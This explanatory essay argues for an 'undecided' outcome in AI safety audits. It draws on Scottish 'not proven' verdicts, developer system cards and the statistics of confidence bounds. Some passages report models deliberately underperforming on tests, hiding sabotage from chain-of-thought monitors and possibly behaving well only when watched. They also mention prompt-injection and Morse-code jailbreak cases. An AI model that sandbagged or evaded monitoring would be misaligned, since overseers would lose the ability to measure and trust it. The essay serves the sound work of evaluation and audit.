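# A "not proven" outcome for AI safety audits: separating "shown safe" from "not shown unsafe"

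## What would a third outcome add to an AI safety audit?

An AI safety audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims about its AI systems, and of the systems and working practices behind those claims. Auditors often rely on evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are inconclusive, and a third outcome, "undecided", would let auditors report that instead of having to choose between "problem found" and "no problem found". The precedent comes from Scottish criminal law, where juries could for centuries return a verdict of "not proven".

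Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to carry out a dangerous task, such as writing code that breaks into a widely used program. It fails every time, and they report "no evidence of dangerous capability". Their report is true, but the same result could come from a model that cannot do the task at all, from one that succeeds once in every hundred attempts on average, which has about a 37 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row, or from one that does the task easily when a user words the request in a way the testers never tried.

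Something close to that last case has happened. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. According to the same document, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, listing the inability to establish an upper bound on capabilities among the limits that present methods cannot overcome. Testing can prove that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails a test may still be capable of more than it showed.

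In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied statistical tests to evaluations that had reported finding no dangerous capability. They found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

### Evaluation, audit, threshold and the two rules

Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes both "evaluation" and "audit" as contested terms, with some people confining evaluation to tests of the model and its outputs and others including studies of its effects on users and society. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. Limiting the term to a test or set of tests usefully separates the test from the judgement that somebody later bases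 on it. An evaluation yields a result, such as no successes in 100 attempts. An auditor combines that result with documents, staff interviews and access to the developer's systems to reach a conclusion about a claim.

To reach a verdict, the auditor must judge the result against a threshold of risk or capability fixed before testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and success criteria before anyone knows the results, so that nobody can fit the standard to the findings.

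Two rules then govern what follows from the conclusion. The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence, and the default rule determines whether the model is released when the evidence is inconclusive. A requirement that the developer produce evidence often comes with a default of no release. The forum post *Shifting the burden of proof* uses American drug regulation as a comparison for AI. There, the manufacturer must do the research, and the drug stays off the market until the government approves it. But a regulator could require a developer to produce safety evidence and still let it release the model while the studies continue.

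Britain lacks most of this apparatus. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The missing elements include definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, safety evidence before release, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. If no authority can stop a release, the default is to allow it, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

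### The three outcomes

A system is *shown safe* when the evidence supports the claim that, under stated conditions, a stated risk lies below a set threshold. It is *shown unsafe* when the evidence supports the claim that the risk lies above the threshold. The result is *undecided* when the evidence supports neither claim.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the first of these in statistical form. They ask when an evaluator who sees *k* successes in *n* independent trials may conclude that the true success rate *p* is below a given threshold *p*₀. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and the auditor runs 100 trials, accepting a conclusion only if chance would produce such a result less than one time in twenty.

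- With no successes, the auditor can place the model below the threshold, because a model that truly succeeded 5 percent of the time would fail all 100 trials in only about 0.6 percent of cases.
- With twelve successes, the auditor can place it above, since a 5 percent model would do that well or better in about 0.4 percent of cases.
- With three successes, the auditor can do neither. A 5 percent model would produce three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

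With a lower threshold of 1 percent, the model with no successes goes from passing to undecided, although neither the model nor the test has changed. Auditors therefore cannot properly claim any of the three outcomes without naming a threshold in their report.

A third outcome would also separate results that a two-way report combines. "Not shown unsafe" covers both a model that passed at 5 percent and a model whose results were inconclusive, so a reader of "no evidence of dangerous capability" cannot tell which one the report describes. A strict regulator who grades systems only "shown safe" or "fail" combines a different pair, giving the same grade to a developer whose test was too small and one whose model repeatedly did the dangerous thing.

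The arithmetic accounts only for chance. It assumes that the testers brought out what the model can do and that the tasks represent the real danger. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer must add before a model's failure on tests amounts to an argument that it is incapable of harm. A red team (people who play the attacker) must first identify how users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that cannot do them cannot cause harm in those ways either. The model must fail the tasks even after further training aimed at them, and there must be grounds to think that such training reliably draws out the ability. The model must remain incapable throughout deployment, and the red team must be about as inventive as the people and systems it imitates.

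Developers have tried to show that a model is safe. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reconstructs the argument. To do such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks were evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The outside reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure and its reliance on tests. It claims to show that the model is safe and gives outsiders separate premises to challenge, which a finding of "no evidence of dangerous capability" does not.

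It is disputed whether any such claim can succeed for a very capable model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that tests of behaviour put no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. A safety argument from behaviour alone must therefore assume cooperation. If that is right, auditors who can only question a model may end up writing "undecided" about most of the systems that people worry about, and readers would learn little from a category that covers nearly everything.

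The objection is a serious one, but it applies more to the evidence than to the third outcome. Auditors can ask for evidence beyond a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want them, at higher levels of assurance, to have access to a model's internal workings and the right to modify it. They also consider tests of versions without safety guardrails necessary for any upper bound on risk. A model could still conceal its abilities, but auditors would have other places to look. If most audits still came back undecided, readers could not tell that from reports with only two outcomes.

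### How far the Scottish comparison holds

A Scottish criminal trial could end in one of three verdicts: guilty, not guilty or not proven. The last two were both acquittals, and no statute defined the difference between them. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the not proven verdict has been unavailable in all new trials since 1 January 2026.

The comparison is attractive because a court and an auditor can both fail to establish a claim without establishing its opposite. *The Three-Verdict Problem* (Whiteley, 2024) contrasts the readings of the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey and his contemporary William Forsyth, and the comparison fits Dicey's best. Dicey thought that when a jury had three verdicts to choose from, "not guilty" must mean that the accused had not committed the crime, which is more than it meant to an English jury. "Not proven" then covered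 every case in which the jury was convinced of neither guilt nor innocence, much as "undecided" would in an audit. For Forsyth, "not guilty" meant only that the prosecution had not proved its case. That left "not proven" for people whom the jury strongly suspected, which Forsyth thought unjust to them.

Whiteley agrees with Dicey on this point, but counts at least eight plausible legal meanings of the verdict, because scholars also disagree about what "guilty" means. Judges told juries that the two acquittals had the same effect, and the appeal court discouraged any attempt to explain the difference.

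In an audit scheme, "undecided" could easily drift towards Forsyth's meaning and come to stand for "probably dangerous". In the numbers above, a model with no successes in 100 trials and a model with three are both undecided against a 1 percent threshold, although the second has done the dangerous thing three times. A report that gives only the label may lead readers to suspect both models equally, or neither.

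Criminal trials are a poor model for safety audits in other respects. An acquittal in Scotland never required proof of innocence. Even on Dicey's reading, "not guilty" described what the jury believed, and the accused did not have to prove anything. A criminal court has good reason to favour the accused when the evidence is inconclusive. An AI model has no comparable claim to the benefit of the doubt, and a regulator can demand positive evidence of safety from the company that wants to sell it.

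A regulator can also give each audit outcome its own consequence. For example, it could allow the release of a system shown safe, refuse release for one shown unsafe, and allow limited release with further testing for one left undecided. In *Beyond Doubt*, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022) stress that Scotland's "not proven" verdict had exactly the same legal effect as "not guilty". The extra verdict could add only a message, and nobody agreed on what that message was. A third audit outcome would also add only a message if the regulator treated undecided systems exactly like safe ones.

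A Scottish acquittal of either sort was also normally final. The *Double Jeopardy (Scotland) Act 2011* allows a new prosecution only if the High Court sets the acquittal aside, after an offence such as interference with a juror, after an admission, or on new evidence. Prosecutors who rely on new evidence may apply only once, and must satisfy the court that reasonable diligence would not have produced it for the first trial and that a conviction is now highly likely. The test for reopening a case is hard to meet in practice. *Crown's 'double jeopardy' application to retry Francis Auld for murder*, in Scottish Legal News, covers the case of a man whose murder trial ended in "not proven" in 1992. Nearly 25 years later the Crown tried to reopen the case based on alleged admissions, and the court refused.

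An undecided auditor can test again, with more trials or better methods. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion lapse once its assumptions stop holding, for instance after a material change to the model, so even "shown safe" would be provisional. Retesting carries a danger that courts avoid. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of recording no successes in a run of 100. A developer who may repeat the test three times and publish the best run will have such a result about three times in four. The auditor therefore has to count every run and decide in advance when to stop, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential procedure that does this.

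### Undecided is different from not tested

"Undecided" should describe only questions that somebody investigated. If the auditors never looked at a risk, the report should call it "not tested" and say why. Brundage and colleagues ask for this separation. They want a scope section to list the risks or types of information that the audit left out and say whether the reason was a lack of resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. The conclusions and the auditor's reservations go elsewhere in the report.

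An undecided result calls for a better test, while an untested risk may call only for permission to begin testing. Giving both the same label would also weaken the incentive to grant access, because a company that kept auditors away from its most worrying system would look no worse than one that opened everything and got an ambiguous answer. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without justification. An outcome therefore applies to a particular claim about a particular risk. The same model could be shown safe against one threshold for help with cyberattacks, undecided on whether it pursues goals of its own, and untested for its effects on vulnerable users.

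Nobody appears to have published a proposal to bring "not proven" into AI auditing under its Scottish name, but the outcome already exists under other names. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out office-style tasks on a computer, sorts every run into safe, unsafe or inconclusive. The researchers define the signs of unsafe behaviour before the run starts, and a single one makes the run unsafe, even if the agent finished its task. When no sign appears, a further check determines whether the surviving records are good enough to call the run safe. If they are not, the run counts as inconclusive.

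## What do AI evaluation reports conclude now?

When a company releases a major AI model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that cover several models together. In these documents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their models with capability thresholds that they wrote themselves, and a model either reaches a threshold or falls short. The explanations that accompany these verdicts are less definite, and some amount to "undecided".

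A model that could help someone build a weapon may still be safe to sell if its safeguards reliably stop it from doing so. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold therefore also claims that its safeguards are good enough, and an auditor would have to judge that claim separately.

### Models that have reached a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, a clear example of "shown unsafe" applied to a capability. OpenAI means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

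OpenAI released the model anyway, on 3 September 2026, after encrypting the stored copies, isolating its internal work more strictly, and starting to monitor the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI added these safeguards in response to the worst grade on its scale, and the case for release came to depend on them.

OpenAI was just as direct in November about two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the company's determination that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold, one level down, for biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol does not. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the tests for High biological capability in a separate section from the tests for Critical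 capability and from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers find the results behind each verdict.

### Models that fall short

A finding that a model lacks an ability is harder to support, and companies support it in several ways. One is to describe where the model failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card concludes that the three GPT-5.6 models stayed below Critical in cybersecurity. Two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out a complete attack on their own. This description shows readers what the models failed to do, but whether the finding counts as "shown safe" or "undecided" depends on whether better tools or more attempts would have let them succeed.

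Developers also compare their models with people. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in automated AI research. It added that outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was consistent with this conclusion. "Consistent with" can describe strong or weak support, because a test too easy or too small to detect the ability would also have produced a consistent result. Google reached a similar conclusion about its newest model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

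Anthropic was less sure about chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 capability threshold concerns the synthesis of known weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns the synthesis of new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, the Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had again placed the company's model short of CB-2, with some uncertainty.

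Both of these verdicts have the form of "shown safe", but that form doesn't indicate how well the evidence supports them. If Anthropic had published only the grade, Mythos 5 would have looked the same as an earlier model that was far from the threshold. Readers can see the difference only because Anthropic added a qualifying sentence, which a two-way grade doesn't require.

Google DeepMind sets early-warning alerts below its capability levels, which gives it time to act before a model reaches them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an assessment in which a model reached neither of two cybersecurity levels, one for autonomous attacks and one for "uplift", or help to human attackers, but did cross the alert for uplift. The autonomy tests were hacking exercises at undergraduate, graduate and professional difficulty. The uplift tests were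 eight challenges that measured reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and avoiding detection. Reporting the alert result lets outsiders see that the model crossed the lower threshold, which they could not have learned from "unreached" alone.

### Safety by comparison with an earlier model

Many conclusions in system cards involve no threshold, only a judgment that a new model is no worse than an old one. In July 2026 the Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made such an argument: Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend), and Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

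The argument is reasonable, but it can be no stronger than the assessment of Fable 5. A flaw that the tests missed in the first model could carry over unnoticed to the second. The baseline also moves. In September, Anthropic put alignment risk for the 5.1 models at low rather than very low. Over a chain of releases, each about as safe as the last, models could become much less safe without a large change appearing in any single card.

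OpenAI made similar comparisons for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of improvement, but it isn't evidence of safety until someone specifies how many flags would be acceptable.

The company reports an absolute figure for prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But if each attack had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 500 times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. Whether 99.79 percent is safe depends on how often people attack the system and how much harm a successful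 attack does, and the percentage doesn't measure either.

On tests that combined text and images, Astra generally did better than its predecessor but scored lower in the hateful content category. OpenAI noted that this drop was not statistically significant. It could be noise, or it could be a real decline that the test was too small to confirm, so "undecided" would describe the result accurately. A busy reader may take "not significant" to mean that nothing changed.

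In a more consequential case from the same card, OpenAI tested whether Astra could conceal its reasoning from the software that monitors its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. When researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI had "not seen evidence" of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides one line of thought inside text that appears to be about something else, and inferred that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The underperformance finding weakens that inference somewhat, because it shows that the model could escape notice when told to.

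Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests. In the change log, it now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. This is close to a definition of an undecided result. In the same card, OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. The two conclusions are compatible, because a developer can show that a model is better aligned than its predecessor without establishing whether it is reliable enough.

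### "Cannot rule out" and precautionary classification

The clearest undecided results in developers' reports are the ones that trigger precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections meant to stop a model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic later explained that, because the model's test scores had improved, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. It called the use of ASL-3 "a precautionary decision".

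The phrase "cannot rule out" is weaker than it may sound, because it gives no probability of danger. It is true of a model that is almost certainly harmless and also of one that is probably harmful. It had practical consequences because of the rule Anthropic attached to it. Anthropic had counted earlier models as below the threshold because it could confidently say they were. When it could no longer say so, it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. In audit terms, the burden of proof was on the claim of safety, and the default was to release the model with stronger protections.

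OpenAI did the same two months later. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and classified it as High in biology and chemistry. A model counted as High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It used nearly identical language in the *GPT-5* system card for the reasoning version of that model.

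Outsiders could understand this fairly easily. In its *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, took the classification of ChatGPT agent to mean that OpenAI believed there was a risk that the system could help novices, and was being cautious. That is a fair reading, though "believes there is a risk" is a little more definite than "do not have definitive evidence". A reader who saw only the word "High" could easily go further and mistake the risk for a known danger.

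OpenAI's later cards used firmer wording. It was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, and by November 2026 it had determined that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. The firmer wording does not necessarily reflect a leap in ability at that release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, found mixed results on its biology benchmarks compared with earlier models, and no "distinct step change" (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz also noted that scores on the tests for High capability had fallen slightly. When one label covers both "might be this capable" and "is this capable", it is hard to tell when a company moved from the first judgement to the second.

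A developer can also take useful precautions before it reaches a firm finding. While GPT-6 Astra was in internal use, OpenAI determined that the model "might reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the company strengthened its safeguards and paused internal workloads that did not comply. By release, it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

The original question is not always settled. Once a company has paid for the stronger safeguards, the answer changes little about how it may deploy the model, so it has less reason to run the expensive studies needed to find it. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic treated the model as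 having CB-1 capability anyway.

This practice lets a developer act on weak evidence without overstating it, and it avoids arguments about whether a borderline model has crossed the line. It is less reliable at the top of the risk scale. Treating a model as High requires a company to add some filters, monitoring and security. If the required precaution were to withhold the model altogether, a company that grades its own models would have a strong incentive to conclude that it could rule the danger out.

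### Claims graded by likelihood

Anthropic's risk reports largely drop the language of passing and failing. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a chain of claims about whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, and most of the claims state a likelihood. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and expected harm from misalignment that the company knows about is low. Severe misalignment that the company does not know about and that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

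Four lines of argument support that last claim:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the processes used to train these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

None of the four lines of evidence is as strong as the conclusion, but together they can support it if they are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a quarter of what they were, four independent lines would cut them to 1/256 of their starting value. But if a single hidden fault could defeat all four, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched, the combined effect might be little better than a quarter. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists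 the related possibilities that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that they may change suddenly as they grow.

This claim matters a lot because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this kind of hidden, pervasive misalignment.

Graded likelihoods give more information than three labels could, but the labels are still useful because somebody has to decide whether to release the model. An auditor would still need a threshold fixed in advance to turn "very unlikely" into "shown safe". Thresholds also change, and the August report records updates to two since the previous risk report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing Anthropic's successive judgements about weapons therefore has to check first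 that they refer to the same threshold.

### What an outside evaluator can conclude

SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a verdict can depend on the version tested. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same underlying model: one with its external biological filters switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with the full set of safeguards intended for the public. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

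One of its tests used requests for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant without the external filters rarely refused them, unlike earlier models SecureBio had tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. An auditor could therefore have correctly written that the model failed, that it passed after a repair, or that the public product never had the problem, depending on which configuration the auditor was describing.

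Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everybody, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A finding about the capability of one applies to both, but a finding that the safeguards work applies only to a configuration that has them.

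### What the companies' frameworks do now

Each company publishes a framework that determines what its verdicts mean in practice, and these frameworks have changed since the precautionary decisions of 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes that such policies have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each capability level required a matching set of protections, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic made the ASL-3 decision under this system. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July mainly covers recommendations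 for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the safety levels now appear in an appendix. It also sets rules for external review of the risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. The policy now relies less on a fixed consequence for crossing a line and more on a reasoned argument that outsiders can criticise. An undecided finding fits easily into such an argument, but it no longer has an obvious consequence of its own.

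OpenAI has kept the more mechanical design. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring people in the thousands, or causing economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires safeguards for models classified as High or Critical, and for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra it requires them even for use inside the company. A precautionary High classification therefore has the same practical effect as a proven one. Scotland's two acquittal verdicts also had the same effect as each other, but under the framework the doubtful case gets the stricter treatment.

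Google DeepMind has added a step below its main thresholds, the "critical capability levels", which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. The company extended the critical levels to harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, introduced the lower step, called "tracked capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article on the update, says that a model reaching one of these levels triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation, once a risk is significant but not yet critical. One of the tracked levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities at issue in the company's earlier argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not covertly cause severe harm.

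A middle level on a scale differs from a third outcome, though the two can look alike. A model at a tracked level has shown a moderate amount of a dangerous ability. If a model is undecided, evaluators cannot tell whether it has very little of that ability or a great deal. A model could also be undecided at the tracked level itself, if testers were unable to establish whether it had reached that level.

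## How many tests does it take to show that a system is safe?

Whether testers can show that a model's rate of harm is below a given level depends largely on how many trials they run. About 300 trials without a harmful result are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system does harm in fewer than one trial in a hundred. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000. Each harmful result raises the number of trials needed. These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the auditor fixed the threshold before seeing any results.

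A trial is one attempt to make the system do something harmful, and the harm rate is the share of such attempts that would succeed in the long run. Auditors can't observe the harm rate directly, so they count harmful results in a limited number of trials and work out which harm rates could plausibly have produced that count.

### From a count to one of three outcomes

The plausible range runs from the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest harm rate compatible with the results, to the upper confidence bound, which is the highest. At 95 percent confidence, the auditor rejects a rate as too high if a system with that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing as few harmful results as the audit found, and as too low if the system would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing as many.

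A system is shown safe if the upper bound lies below the threshold, shown unsafe if the lower bound lies above it, and undecided if the threshold falls between the two. With a threshold of 1 percent, four possible results come out like this:

| Harmful results | Trials | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0.99% | Shown safe |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 2.95% | Undecided |
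| 3 | 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | Undecided |
| 10 | 300 | 1.8% | 5.6% | Shown unsafe |

The upper bound for a clean result takes only a few steps to derive. A system with harm rate *p* gets through one trial without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

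*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 1 percent for 300 clean trials and 3 percent for 100.

The rule of three is inaccurate when there are few trials. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) repeatedly ran nine AI models on office tasks to see whether any task led a model to do irreversible damage on every run. In the main set of results, five model-task pairings produced damage, and none did so every time. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of damaging pairings that fail on every run at 60 percent, while the exact formula gives 45.1 percent.

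The same equation gives the number of trials without a failure needed for a chosen threshold: 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the number as roughly three billion.

An auditor needs many more trials to meet a low threshold if any of the results are harmful. In 300 trials, an auditor can call a system safe at the 1 percent threshold only if there are no harmful results. One to six harmful results leave the verdict undecided, and seven or more show that the system is unsafe. If one harmful result occurs, the auditor needs 473 trials in total to bring the upper bound below 1 percent. With two it takes 628, and with three it takes 773.

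*CORE-RL* (2026), which covers programs trained by trial and error, finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold. It recommends adding trials only while the early results leave a realistic chance of certification. If a system's true harm rate exactly equals the threshold, the audit will end undecided at least nine times in ten, however many trials the auditor runs.

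### Why a non-significant result does not show absence

Many evaluation reports use a significance test instead of a threshold. The analyst assumes that there is no effect, for example that a new model is no more harmful than the old one, and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) points out that this test can provide evidence against the assumption but never for it.

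A small test rarely produces data surprising enough to be significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that counted a replication as successful when neither the original experiment nor the repeat was significant. Researchers can nearly always meet that criterion by using small enough samples. Similarly, a developer could report "no significant increase in harm" after testing very few prompts.

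The terminology adds to the confusion. Textbooks often say that a test ends in a decision to reject or accept a hypothesis, and "accept" sounds like a positive finding. According to *Statistical significance and its critics*, Jerzy Neyman, one of the method's founders, used "accept" only as shorthand for "do not reject".

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption of no difference. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A small test usually can't reject it, so failing to find a difference no longer counts in the developer's favour.

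Suppose an old model gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and a new one gives 16. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about −0.2 to +1.4 points if the analyst allows a 5 percent chance of error on each side. The increase is not statistically significant, yet the new model could plausibly give harmful answers more than twice as often as the old one. If a regulator had set the margin at one point, the comparison would be undecided because the range includes values above and below it.

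With 10,000 prompts for each model and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The increase would then be statistically significant, but the test would also show that the new model stays within the margin. The regulator needs to know whether the increase is acceptable, and a report that gives only its significance leaves that out.

Comparing the harm rates of two models requires large samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 adversarial prompts, the chance is only 22.6 percent. If none of those 520 prompts produces harm, they are more than enough to show that a single model's harm rate is below 1 percent. Many of the conclusions in system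 cards are comparisons between models, so they need the larger samples.

### How often would a safe system pass?

For a fixed threshold, the equivalence test needs to check only one direction, because a system may be much safer than required. It then becomes the one-sided test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose for claims that a dangerous capability is absent. Its null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above the threshold, so it gives the same answer as the upper confidence bound.

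The power of such a test is the chance that a safe system will pass. Against a 1 percent threshold, a test of 100 trials has no power, because even zero harmful results leaves the upper bound at 2.95 percent. With 299 trials, a system that does harm once in a thousand attempts would pass about 74 percent of the time, and the result would otherwise be undecided. If the evaluator runs 628 trials and allows up to two harmful results, the same system passes about 97 percent of the time, with no increase in the risk of clearing a system that does harm 1 percent of the time.

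This explains what was wrong with the published evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found to be underpowered. Even if the models lacked the capability, the tests had little chance of showing its absence at the thresholds in question. An auditor can do this calculation before running any trials, and should redesign a test whose only possible results are "undecided" and "shown unsafe".

Testing several capabilities also raises the risk of a mistaken "shown safe". If an auditor tests ten capabilities, each with a 5 percent risk of this mistake, the chance of making it at least once can reach 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten is allowed 0.5 percent. At a 1 percent threshold, that raises the number of clean trials needed per capability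 from 299 to 528.

The correction matters most when readers will rely on each finding separately. If a regulator allows release only when all ten capabilities are shown absent, the uncorrected tests limit the risk of a wrong release to 5 percent, because a system that exceeds even one threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that threshold.

### How much is a clean result worth?

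Confidence bounds leave open how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses about the system. Under one, risk is elevated and the harm rate is *p*ᵤ. Under the other, risk is acceptable and the harm rate is a lower figure, *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

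Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means that it is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable. A reader multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it.

A clean result from a given number of tests is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Suppose a system responds to 520 prompts without a harmful answer. If the hypotheses are harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and a reader who started at even odds should now put the chance of elevated risk at about 7 percent. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same reader should only move from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

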